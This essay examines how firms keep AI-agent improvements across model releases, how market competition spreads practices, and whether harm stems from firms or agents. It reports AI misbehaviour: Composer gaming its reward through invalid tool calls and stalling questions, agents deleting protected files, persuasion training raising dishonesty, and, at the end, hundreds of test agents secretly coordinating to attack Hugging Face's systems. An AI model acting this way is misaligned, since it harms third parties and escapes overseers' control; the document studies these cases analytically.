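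Most of ACE's benefit depended on these small, itemized updates. On the easier AppWorld tasks, they raised the average score from 53.3% to 70.3%, while having the model rewrite the notes in full raised it only to 56.9%. Some evidence also suggests that the lessons build on one another. An agent that started the test with notes from earlier training tasks averaged 59.5% across easier and harder tasks, while one that started with an empty file and took notes as it went averaged 56.1%.

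ACE works much better when the agent can tell whether it succeeded. In AppWorld, the agent sees whether its code ran. On a test of labelling financial terms, where the agent had no such signal, taking notes as it went lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct answer after each attempt, accuracy rose to 76.7%. An agent handling refunds seldom gets such clear signals.

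Longer runs are less encouraging. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed seven memory systems, including ACE, to step 400, and each declined from its peak in at least one setting. In a second test, a coding agent was free to manage its own memory. With all four models tested, accuracy rose above the no-memory level and then fell. By step 400, GLM 5.2 had returned to its starting accuracy and DeepSeek V4 Pro was doing worse than with no memory. Some decline from a peak would appear by chance, since a score that fluctuates randomly will usually end below its highest value. But chance is a less convincing explanation when all four models rise and then fall, and one ends below its starting point.

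*Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found a likely cause in two systems, Mem0 and MemU, that turn each session into notes. As sessions got longer, both wrote fewer and less informative notes and lost details needed to answer later questions. A retailer that keeps the original traces can rebuild the notes if they deteriorate. It should be equally careful when a model edits its policy documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) studies how a model's early mistakes compound when it edits the same files over many sessions.

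### Moving lessons to a new model

When a vendor replaces a model, the same notes can have different effects. Practitioners have reported that new releases broke their workflows, and experiments on moving prompts between models help explain why.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, found that a prompt written for one model often does substantially worse on a second model than a prompt optimized for the second. Their system searches for the best prompt for each model on a small set of tasks. By comparing each pair of prompts, it learns how to convert a prompt for the old model into one for the new. It can then convert prompts for other tasks without a new search.

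A prompt that a firm carries over to a new model may still be better than that model's ordinary prompt, even if it falls short of a tailor-made one, but results vary widely. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized prompts for 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, then tried each prompt on the other ten. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than with the receiving model's own starting prompt. Results were better in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where 31 of 49 transfers between models improved accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 reduced it and two made no difference. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the other seven worse, while another prompt helped all seven. Perhaps the first had corrected faults that the other models did not share.

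Other experiments found that prompts kept much of their benefit when moved to another model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts shortened for one model usually worked on others, though one failed on all five it was tried on. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) moved creative-writing prompts to a small model, where they produced 64–67% of the increase in variety and 79–83% of the increase in novelty that prompts designed for that model did. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned on a smaller model raised a stronger model's score on one task from 72.5% to 80%. The stronger model benefited less than the smaller one, which reached 91% with the same instructions.

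Part of this variation may depend on what a prompt contains. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) divided prompts for extracting product details into three parts. The meaning of the task, such as the definition of "display size", carried over reliably between models, but the required output format and the conventions of a particular vendor needed rework. The system kept the first part word for word and searched for new versions of the other two, using 128,000 labelled examples from an online shop's catalogue. The resulting prompts performed as well as ones that experts had adapted by hand, with 97% less manual work.

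For one model, Nova Lite, the accuracy score was 75.1% with an unadapted prompt, 76.5% with automatic adaptation and 76.6% with an expert's version. That is a small loss for a clearly defined task. But an average can hide the failures that matter most to a firm. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), compliance was 97.1% with one model and 93.8% with another that had the same stored state, so non-compliance more than doubled, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

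### What survives the change

Lessons about the business carry over to a new model better than lessons about the old model do. The retailer's order records, its courier lookup and its block on double payments will work with any model that can use them. The evaluation set carries over too, because the right decision about a cracked lid does not depend on which model makes it. It is probably the most valuable of these to keep, since the retailer can use it to find out which of its other lessons still work. Venkataraman and colleagues could adapt prompts automatically only because they had labelled examples to score each attempt.

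Workarounds for one model's faults often become useless when the model is replaced, as did the code that Anthropic's engineers wrote to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up its work too early. Soft prompts, which are strings of numbers found by training and used in place of written instructions, are an extreme case. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Don't Start Over* that these prompts become obsolete when the underlying model changes. Ordinary prompts can be partly tied to one model, because the same file may state the returns policy in one line and correct a model's bad habit in the next. If the retailer records the reason for each line, it will know which lines to test first after a switch.

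A new model release can make a workaround obsolete without making the service worse. Suppose the agent settles 70% of cases in a plain harness and the retailer's improvements bring it to 86%. The next model settles 80% in the plain harness because it no longer makes some of the old mistakes, so the retailer's improvements now add only 8 points instead of 16, for a total of 88%. Customers are better off, but the retailer's lead over a shop that made no improvements has halved. If the new model had settled only 76% in the plain harness, the total would have fallen to 84%.

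### How much a firm can accumulate

A made-up example shows the effect of this loss over several years. Suppose the retailer's team adds 8 points between one release and the next, measured against the same model in a plain harness, and each release wipes out half of the accumulated gain. The team has 8 points before the first release and keeps 4. It adds 8 more to reach 12 before the second release, and the same steps give it 14 before the third and 15 before the fourth. As the team keeps working, the gain approaches 16 points just before each release and 8 just after, but it never exceeds 16.

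For other cases, let g be the points added between releases and r the share that survives each release. In the long run, the gain just before a release must equal g plus the surviving share of the previous gain, so

S = g + rS, and therefore S = g/(1 − r).

Just after the release, the gain is rS. With g at 8 points, the results are as follows.

| Share that survives a release | Gain just before the fifth release | Long-run range |
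|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 points | 0 to 8 |
| 25% | 10.7 | 2.7 to 10.7 |
| 50% | 15.5 | 8 to 16 |
| 75% | 24.4 | 24 to 32 |
| 90% | 32.8 | 72 to 80 |
| 100% | 40.0 | No limit in the formula |

The formula doesn't account for the fact that an agent can settle at most 100% of cases, so the last two rows describe early improvement better than the final level. A retailer that keeps half of its gains is close to its long-run peak by the fifth release, while one that keeps 90% is still less than halfway there. Raising the share that survives from 50% to 75% doubles the long-run peak, as would doubling the speed at which the team works.

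Based on the creative-writing results, r would be between about 0.64 and 0.83, and the long-run peak would be roughly 22 to 47 points. Based on *Surrogate Fidelity*, r would be zero or below. Both findings concern only prompts, and a firm whose gains come mainly from tools and corrected documents should keep more of those gains.

More frequent releases lower the maximum gain. If new models arrive twice as often and each still voids half of the gain, the team adds only 4 points between releases and the range falls to between 4 and 8. The retailer could skip every second release to protect its work, but it would go without the better weights until the next one, and it can't keep the old model past its retirement date.

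In all but the last row, the gains level off. They compound only if old lessons help the team find new ones. Suppose each point that survives a release allows the team to find c extra points before the next. The gain just before the next release is then 8 + r(1 + c)S, which keeps growing if r(1 + c) is greater than 1. If half the gain survives, each surviving point must lead to more than one new point, which seems unlikely. If 90% survives, a little over 0.11 of a point is enough. A good set of tests could plausibly have that effect because it makes every later change easier to check. Nobody seems to have measured c in a working firm. It corresponds closely to whether an agent in its tenth month draws on what it learned in the first nine, as a clerk does.

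### Why Cursor retrains its model

Some firms store lessons in the weights instead. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, offers models from other vendors but also trains its own, called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains Composer on data from people's use of it and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

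Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor then tests the new version on its evaluation sets and releases it if it finds no significant loss of ability. This resembles the retailer's learning loop, except that nobody has to work out why each case failed or write a rule to prevent a repeat.

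Jackson and colleagues explain that simulated coding tasks can reproduce a computer well but not its user. Training on real sessions removes that problem. In an A/B test, edits by the retrained Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the post does not compare them with what the same effort spent on the harness would have achieved.

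Cost is another good reason to retrain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which limits its freedom to set prices. On CursorBench, a test Cursor builds from its users' sessions, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at $0.55 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 63.8% at $7.59, and Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% at $18.02. Cursor's training therefore produced a much cheaper model than the leading ones, but even on Cursor's own test, a firm that wanted only the highest score would still have rented Fable 5.

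Cursor's choice is therefore weaker evidence against adaptation outside the weights than it first appears, though it does suggest that notes handle some kinds of feedback poorly. A programmer who undoes an edit usually gives no reason, and a single undo may mean very little. Training can combine millions of such reactions without anyone putting the lesson into words, so it may answer Patel's point about skill that nobody can write down.

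Training can also build a written lesson into a model's weights. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, where Composer 2.5 had gone wrong. Cursor then used the model's output with the hint as an example to train it to respond the same way without the hint. A lesson learned this way takes up no space in the context and does not have to be retrieved.

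Training can also put bad lessons into a model's weights, where they are harder to spot than a bad line in a file. Cursor at first discarded sessions from training if Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since the reward did not punish it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

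Few firms could copy this method. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and needs large batches even at Cursor's scale, and the retailer has only 1,000 cases a day. Cursor also pools the reactions of all its users, and when it described the method it was still exploring versions for particular organizations. A customer with unusual coding rules would still have to write them down for the agent. Frequent retraining can improve a model for programmers in general while leaving each firm's own lessons outside the weights.

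Firms that store lessons in a model's weights also face the problem of replacing the model. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor has since told committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models. It has also been training a larger model from scratch. Cursor can't simply copy the adjustments it made to Kimi's weights into a different network, but it can reuse the records of users' sessions, the code that calculates rewards and the evaluation sets. These are much the same kinds of assets that the retailer keeps when it changes vendors. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, also kept Cursor's agent harness when it renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's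 *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product's terminal tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google.

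## How strongly competition selects among firms

The kitchenware retailer may lose half its improvements with each new model, but refund handling could still improve across the market if customers moved to the shops that did it best. Critch and Hendrycks both rely on competition to spread profitable arrangements in this way. Economists have disagreed since 1950 about how much competition can achieve when firms don't know what works.

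### Selection without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still driving is on that road. These travellers were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. In the same way, a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its reasons for acting as it does.

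Survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Alchian also explains why managers' answers are a poor guide to what a market will do. Suppose wages rise and every manager says he hasn't changed his workforce. Firms that already employed fewer people relative to their equipment now have a cost advantage, and more of them survive, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers anyway. A survey in which every retailer denied cutting staff because of AI would be inconclusive for the same reason.

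In 1953, Milton Friedman went further, arguing that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, because firms that came close would prosper and the others would run out of money. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a review of the field, points out that Alchian had claimed much less. In Alchian's account, competition favours the better of the existing firms and cannot select a way of handling refunds that no shop has tried.

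Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a dissertation he finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that his industry models gave different answers depending on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. One important condition is that successful behaviour persists. A shop that finds a good refund policy by chance may grow, but its growth won't spread the policy if the shop drops it the next year. Winter (1987) called the selection argument a "crutch" for standard theory in his encyclopedia entry *Competition and Selection*.

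*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later work that found more problems. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes its expected dividends keeps too little money in reserve to survive every run of losses, so maximizing profit does not maximize the chance of survival. Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. As firms grow, they change the prices that everyone faces, which can change which firms are the most profitable.

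### How fast a better practice spreads

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses, takes a simpler form when it refers to market shares. If z is again a trait such as a shop's success rate on refunds, and w is now the shop's market share next year divided by its share this year, the change in the market average is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E′(Δz),

where E′ is an average weighted by next year's shares. As before, the first term is the change due to selection and the second is the change within firms, which includes both what they work out for themselves and what they copy.

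Suppose firms with 10% of the market use a better practice, and their size relative to their rivals grows by a fraction g each year. If p is the practice's share of the market, the ratio p/(1 − p) is multiplied by 1 + g every year. It starts at 1/9 and must reach 1 for the practice to hold half the market, which takes

t = ln 9 / ln(1 + g) years.

This is about 23 years when g is 10% and about 5.4 years when g is 50%. Both are long compared with the life of a model. Over the sixteen months that GPT-5 was to stay available, a 10% advantage would have raised the practice's share from 10% to 11.2%, and a 50% advantage would have raised it to 16%.

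The practice spreads much faster when firms also copy it. Suppose that each year, firms that do a tenth of the business still done without the practice adopt it. In the first year, selection adds 0.9 percentage points to the practice's share of business, and copying adds 8.9.

| How the practice spreads | Time to reach half the market |
|---|---|
| Users grow 10% a year relative to rivals, no copying | 23 years |
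| Users grow 50% a year relative to rivals, no copying | 5.4 years |
| A tenth of the remaining business copies each year, no growth advantage | 5.6 years |
| 10% growth advantage, and a tenth copies each year | Between 4 and 5 years |
| 10% growth advantage, and a tenth copies each year but half the copies fail | Between 7 and 8 years |

Even modest copying does more to spread a practice among firms than a 10% growth advantage does. Copying also shortens the time that the first users stay ahead, which reduces the reward for finding the practice.

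A growth advantage of 50% would be unusual, because profit does not turn directly into growth. The draft conference paper *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) points out that owners differ in how much profit they reinvest. A growing firm may also have to offer higher wages to attract staff.

Traits also come in bundles. Holm and colleagues adapt a method from biology that separates the direct effect of a trait on growth from the effects of other traits that tend to occur with it. For two traits, the change in the first that results from selection is

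Var(z₁)β₁ + Cov(z₁, z₂)β₂,

where each β is the direct effect of that trait on growth. Suppose z₁ is refund quality and z₂ is spending on advertising, both measured in standard deviations. Good refunds raise growth a little (β₁ = 0.02) and advertising raises it more (β₂ = 0.06), but shops with good refunds tend to advertise less, with a covariance of −0.5. The sum is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01. Refund quality across the market gets slightly worse each year, even though it helps every shop that has it.

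*Evolutionary Logics* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on its skill and on chance events with lasting effects. If extreme luck is common enough, the best performers are increasingly the luckiest firms, and selection can work against the most skilled ones.

### Whether firms copy well enough to evolve

Even strong selection among firms would not necessarily produce anything complicated. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that competition among firms lacks the accurate copying over many generations that made biological evolution powerful. A gene with a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can a second gene that depends on the first begin to spread. Genes last that long because DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters. Firms seldom have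 offspring, and a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If the resemblance fades after four generations, the effects of selection can't accumulate for longer than that.

Yudkowsky agrees that incompetent firms go bankrupt, but compares this to short-lived stars disappearing from the sky. The surviving stars do not pass on their longevity to new ones. He concludes that people design the complex features of firms, and that bankruptcy contributes only a few bits of information. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. If half of all shops fail in each of ten rounds, competition can pick out one arrangement in 1,024, which is ten bits, whereas a one-page prompt takes thousands of bits to specify.

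One reader replied that firms copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Alchian had made the same point in 1950, when he called imitation the economic counterpart of heredity. Another reader doubted that copying is so easy, observing that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control by the mid-1980s, although advocates had promoted it since the 1930s.

Firms can copy a practice more accurately when it consists of prompts and code, since a prompt can be copied exactly from one shop to another. A software company could also install the same refund agent in fifty shops within a week, so a configuration can spread without any shop opening new branches. This meets two of Yudkowsky's conditions for selection, accurate copying and frequent reproduction, far better than firms did in 2007. He also requires a lasting link between a trait and growth, which is harder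 to achieve.

### What spreads and what stays behind

Firms can most easily copy what others publish or sell. OpenAI publicly described the two settings that tripled its model's score on the puzzle games, and any customer can turn them on. A rival can also return a kettle to the retailer to see how its agent treats customers. But once every shop uses the same settings, competition can no longer favor one shop over another because of them.

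The retailer's instruction file, test cases and customer records are private, and much of their content would be useless to other firms. The note about cracked lids, for example, wouldn't help a shop that doesn't stock that supplier's kettles. If the rival uses a different model, the prompt may even make its results worse, as happened when chess prompts were moved between models.

A firm's practice is also spread over many people. Levinthal (2012) quotes an essay in which Winter says that no one in a large firm knows what is going on. A firm can use a technique even if each person knows only their own job. A rival that hired one of the retailer's engineers would get the reasoning behind the prompts but not the supervisor's sense of which suppliers to watch, and some of the prompts might not work without the supervisor.

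Practices that give a firm a lasting advantage tend to be hard for outsiders to copy, so competition alone is unlikely to build up a complex AI-run firm through many small steps. The main exception is a single owner with many sites, who can copy private practices exactly and send people to adapt them.

Some consequential changes take only a few steps. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader imagines self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them from multiplying. If a single mutation removed that circuit from one copy, its descendants could take over without evolving any new structure. Removing human approval from the refund process is similar, because an engineer can do it by deleting a few lines of the harness, and a rival who hears that it saved money can do the same. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition will produce firms without people,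 but not that it will spread the removal of supervisors.

### What productivity records show

Economists can estimate how much selection contributes to productivity growth by following factories and shops over time. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) used census records of American manufacturing plants from 1977 and 1987. They measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used, and divided its growth into four parts.

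| Source of growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Plants became more productive, counted at their original size | 48% |
| Plants that were already more productive than average gained market share | −8% |
| Plants gained share while their productivity rose | 34% |
| New plants replaced less productive ones that closed | 26% |

The third row combines improvement with growth, so it could count towards either. A second method, which averages each plant's share over the two years, removes this row and gives 65% for improvement within plants, 10% for shifts between surviving plants and 25% for openings and closures. By either method, selection among surviving plants contributed little. Openings and closures contributed about a quarter, partly because the new plants had newer designs.

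In a 2006 study of American retailing in the 1990s, by contrast, the same three economists found that store openings and closures accounted for virtually all the growth in labour productivity. Much of this growth came from national chains opening productive new stores while much less productive single shops closed. Chains can copy their practices from site to site, so these results suggest that selection becomes much stronger when copying is accurate. They also suggest that a chain with a good refund agent is a bigger threat to small kitchenware shops than they are to each other.

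European evidence resembles the manufacturing results. In *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) compared manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Improvement within firms again contributed more to productivity growth than shifts of activity between them, and differences in firms' productivity explained only a minority of the differences in their growth.

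Selection may also have weakened. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) followed American businesses from the 1980s to the 2010s and found that the same productivity advantage led to less growth in later years. None of these studies covers a period in which ordinary firms used language models, which might make new practices easier to copy or rival firms cheaper to start.

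### When rivals rent the same model

Competition can select among firms only where they differ, and firms that rent the same few models differ in one less way. If a firm's growth changes by a constant amount b for each unit of a trait z, the selection term in the Price equation equals b × Var(z). Halving the standard deviation of success rates among firms therefore cuts the effect of selection to a quarter.

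Much variation remains for now, because the same weights can perform very differently in different harnesses, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the terminal tasks. But this variation will shrink if most firms adopt the settings vendors recommend or buy the same finished agent.

Firms that share a model also share its faults, and competition among them does not remove these. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction but does not become more common, because it helps every member equally. Similarly, if a new model improves every shop's refunds by five points, no shop gains customers from another. If the model instead wrongly rejects one valid claim in twenty at every shop, no shop loses customers to another either. The fault can persist until some shop switches vendors or goes back to employing clerks and customers notice the difference.

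### Whether AI favours large firms

If AI gives large firms an advantage that smaller ones can't match, competition will weaken as a few big companies take over the market. A large retailer can run A/B tests that a small shop can't, and it can spread the cost of a good harness over more sales. *Evolutionary Logics* adds that large organizations can survive without being strong competitors, because their size protects them from failure.

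Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, measured AI use among listed American companies by the share of job advertisements in which employers asked for AI skills. Across 88 industries between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI hiring was associated with an increase of about 8 percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. Across 86 industries between 2019 and 2025, the increase was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero.

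One paper models AI adoption as having a fixed cost. At first only large firms can justify that cost, and cheaper AI helps them take business from the rest. Later, smaller firms adopt AI too and win some of that business back. In the model, concentration starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI. The paper puts current use among American firms at about 18%, so it predicts that further adoption will reduce concentration.

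A small error in the model could reverse this forecast, since 18% is just past the turning point. The paper is also an incomplete draft, and listed companies are weak evidence about independent shops. In both periods, industries with faster growth in AI hiring also had larger increases in markups, the gap between prices and costs. A wide gap lets an inefficient firm stay in business longer, so selection could be weak even in an industry that was becoming less concentrated.

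The OECD expects AI to help small firms in some ways, because a small team can do work that once needed a large skilled staff. But the cost of fitting AI into a business and limited access to data may hold them back. Vendors' terms also matter. A small shop can compete on service if it can adapt a rented agent and take its records elsewhere. Otherwise, it will offer much the same service as the vendor's other customers.

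### Copying and expectation

Over the life of one model, direct selection is probably only a small part of the pressure on firms. Even a 10% growth advantage barely changes market shares in sixteen months, and among American factories, closures and openings contributed about a quarter of productivity growth over a decade. Selection is likely to be stronger in retailing, where chains can replace small shops, but that too takes years. Most of the change in the next few years should therefore happen inside existing firms, as they copy rivals, learn from their own results and act on what they expect.

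Productivity records do not separate these causes, so nobody can give each a percentage. Adoption figures suggest that expectations matter a lot. In McKinsey's survey, many more large firms were scaling AI agents than a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings had not risen. Selection depends on profits that firms have already made, and imitation depends on another firm having already succeeded. Many of these firms seem to be acting before either has happened, because they expect AI to be profitable or fear that rivals will profit from it first. The duty on directors that Ziekenoppasser-Powell describes also pressures firms to act on expectations.

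Alchian gives another reason for firms to copy each other, which is that copying spares managers a decision and makes their mistakes easier to excuse. If a retailer automated its refunds when everyone else did and then lost customers, it could blame business conditions, but a retailer that kept its clerks and lost money would have to defend its choice. This pressure exists whether or not automation is profitable.

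Researchers could separate the causes better by recording when each firm removes human review. If firms remove it only after a rival's profits rise, they are copying success. If they remove it when a rival announces a plan to do so, they are acting on expectations, which could change quickly if the first few firms to remove review did badly.

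## Whether the danger lies in the firm or in the AI agent

Suppose the retailer dismisses its supervisors because its rivals are about to do the same, and its refund agent then causes serious damage. Some people will blame the retailer for leaving the agent unsupervised. Others will say that a well-made agent would have behaved properly without supervision. The remedies also differ, because retraining can fix a faulty agent but not a firm's bad goals.

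### The replacement test

One way to approach such a dispute is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if another model had done the same job for the same firm, or if a rival had owned the shop and used the same model.

The retailer may score its agent by the share of requests it closes, and so keep a version that wears customers down. The cause then lies mainly in the firm, because another model would probably have ended up doing the same, while a rival retailer that telephoned a few customers each week would have found the problem and dropped that version. If the agent instead breaks into the courier's computers to read records it has no access to, the agent's conduct is a cause, because a model that asked the customer about the parcel would have done no harm.

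Some harms can require both the firm and the AI agent. Testing for a cause by removing it and checking whether the harm remains can also miss a cause if another would produce the same harm. If fifty shops dismiss their refund clerks in the same year, removing any one shop from the market changes almost nothing, yet the shops together put the clerks out of work. One then has to imagine changing the conditions under which all the shops compete.

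*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if their own detection system reports an attack. In one version of the story, the system retaliates automatically. In another, a person watches the screen under public orders to retaliate. A false alarm leads to the same war in both versions, because the mutual threats are dangerous whether a machine or a person carries them out.

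Kulveit and colleagues distinguish gradual disempowerment from two more familiar dangers, deliberate misuse of AI and a sudden attempt by the AI itself to seize power. The most serious misuse by a firm would be its leaders using obedient AI to take control of a country. The replacement test gives a different result for each of these dangers.

| Route | With another model | With another firm | Must the agent itself learn? |
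|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seeks power | Harm is avoided, unless the other model has the same tendency | Harm still occurs if the firm gives the same model the same access | Not in its weights, though a long scheme needs stored notes |
| A small group uses obedient AI to gain control | Harm still occurs if the model is as capable and as obedient | Harm is avoided, unless the other firm's leaders want the same thing | No, because the group can learn and can switch to newer models |
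| Many firms together displace people | Harm still occurs | Harm still occurs | No, but somebody or something must keep each firm's arrangements up to date |

Only the first route depends on what the agent is inclined to do. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that artificial superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. On this view, people who find a rogue AI implausible are wrong to conclude that they are safe. The third route does not depend on any particular firm either. Its cause is competition between firms, so the label "the firm" is slightly misleading.

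### What a firm rewards

The argument for blaming firms is that they decide what counts as success, give the agent access to their systems and keep the versions of the agent that score best. If a firm chooses a poor measure of success, the agent can then behave badly even though the model's weights never change.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows this with a small game. Two agents each choose from a list of options with posted values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that agent must give up a reward of 0.35 for its own work and pay a fee of 0.10. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose the best safe option.

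Malenfant used GEPA, the prompt search described earlier, to improve the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100.0%, but the rate at which agents checked for each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest posted value was always the unsafe one, so the agents could succeed by avoiding it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one.

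A firm that watched only the success rate would have released this prompt and lost its safety checks without noticing. Malenfant also tried a search that credits a prompt only when the information from a check improves the outcome. Prompts found this way kept working under all three patterns, so in this case replacing the measure was enough to remove the fault without changing the weights.

Researchers had already reported openly harmful results with fixed weights. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Alexander Pan and three co-authors had GPT-4 rewrite tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging. The tweets also became more toxic. In another task, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its work. This is called in-context reward hacking, in which feedback in the context pushes a model toward a higher score and worse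 side effects.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models, all old by 2026. Without safeguards, toxicity rose over the rounds in 55% to 85% of runs, depending on the model. Random fluctuation alone would make it rise in about half of runs, so the lowest figure is only slightly above chance, but the average trend was upward for every model. Swapping one of these models for another would have changed the amount of harm without removing it.

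The researchers also made agents compete by showing all of them the most engaging tweet from each round. Although they say that competition strongly reinforced the harm, toxicity rose in 69% of GPT-4's runs with competition and 76% without it. The experiment is evidence that optimizing for engagement can be harmful, but not that competition makes the harm worse.

Their remedy does not change the weights. The model first writes three to five safety rules for the task, then produces several candidate answers and selects one that is both safe and effective. This reduced the share of GPT-4 runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37%. In a test on tasks involving tools, a version with three candidates reduced unsafe conduct from 19% to 4%, but each task took 24 calls to the model instead of about five. A firm can therefore make its agent much safer without a better model, but the extra calls add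 costs that a firm with cheaper rivals has a reason to avoid.

Some firms do select model versions for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat product whose developers released eight more versions after its public launch in July 2024. They A/B tested new versions against previous ones, measuring how widely and how deeply people engaged. Engagement grew overall, despite a setback with one version. The developers were updating the model's weights, and growing engagement isn't a harm in itself. But if a version had held people's attention by misleading them, that attention would still have counted in its favour.

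### When competition changes the weights

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition that changes models through training. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

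The trained models became more persuasive and, for the most part, less honest. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The rates of harm were mostly low in absolute terms. El and Zou report in their abstract that misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14.0%, but this was an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. They pair this figure with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is more concerning because the rate nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

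Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same pressure. Rewarding whatever wins an audience usually increased dishonesty, but its effect on a particular kind of dishonesty depended on the model, so El and Zou's results support both diagnoses.

A retailer can't train a frozen model on its customers' choices in this way, but it could apply similar pressure by keeping whichever prompts sell the most kettles. The tweet experiments suggest that this can do harm. El and Zou did not compare the two methods, so it is unknown whether selecting prompts would have made their models as dishonest as training did.

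### Different models under the same incentives

If incentives explained everything, models in the same position would behave alike. Malenfant tested this by scripting the partner's moves and varying how much of the credit for team success went to the agent that paid for a check. The check always benefited the team. It benefited the agent only if the agent's share of the credit was greater than

0.35 + k,

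where k is the fee and 0.35 is the reward it gave up. With a fee of 0.10, the agent needed more than 45% of the credit.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly. It never checked when its share was just below the break-even point and always checked when its share was just above it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both Claude models could correctly say which choice had the higher payoff, and in their written reasons they sometimes put the partner's safety first. A firm that gave its agents poor incentives would therefore have got much more checking from Fable 5 than from Sol.

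This good conduct did not continue in the full game, where both agents acted freely. Fable 5 checked only 5.6% of the time when the fee was 0.15, and never when the fee was 0.40. A firm can't assume that a model that behaves well in one arrangement will behave well in another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that the danger lies in the agent comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents found a way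 to exchange messages and that roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face's systems.

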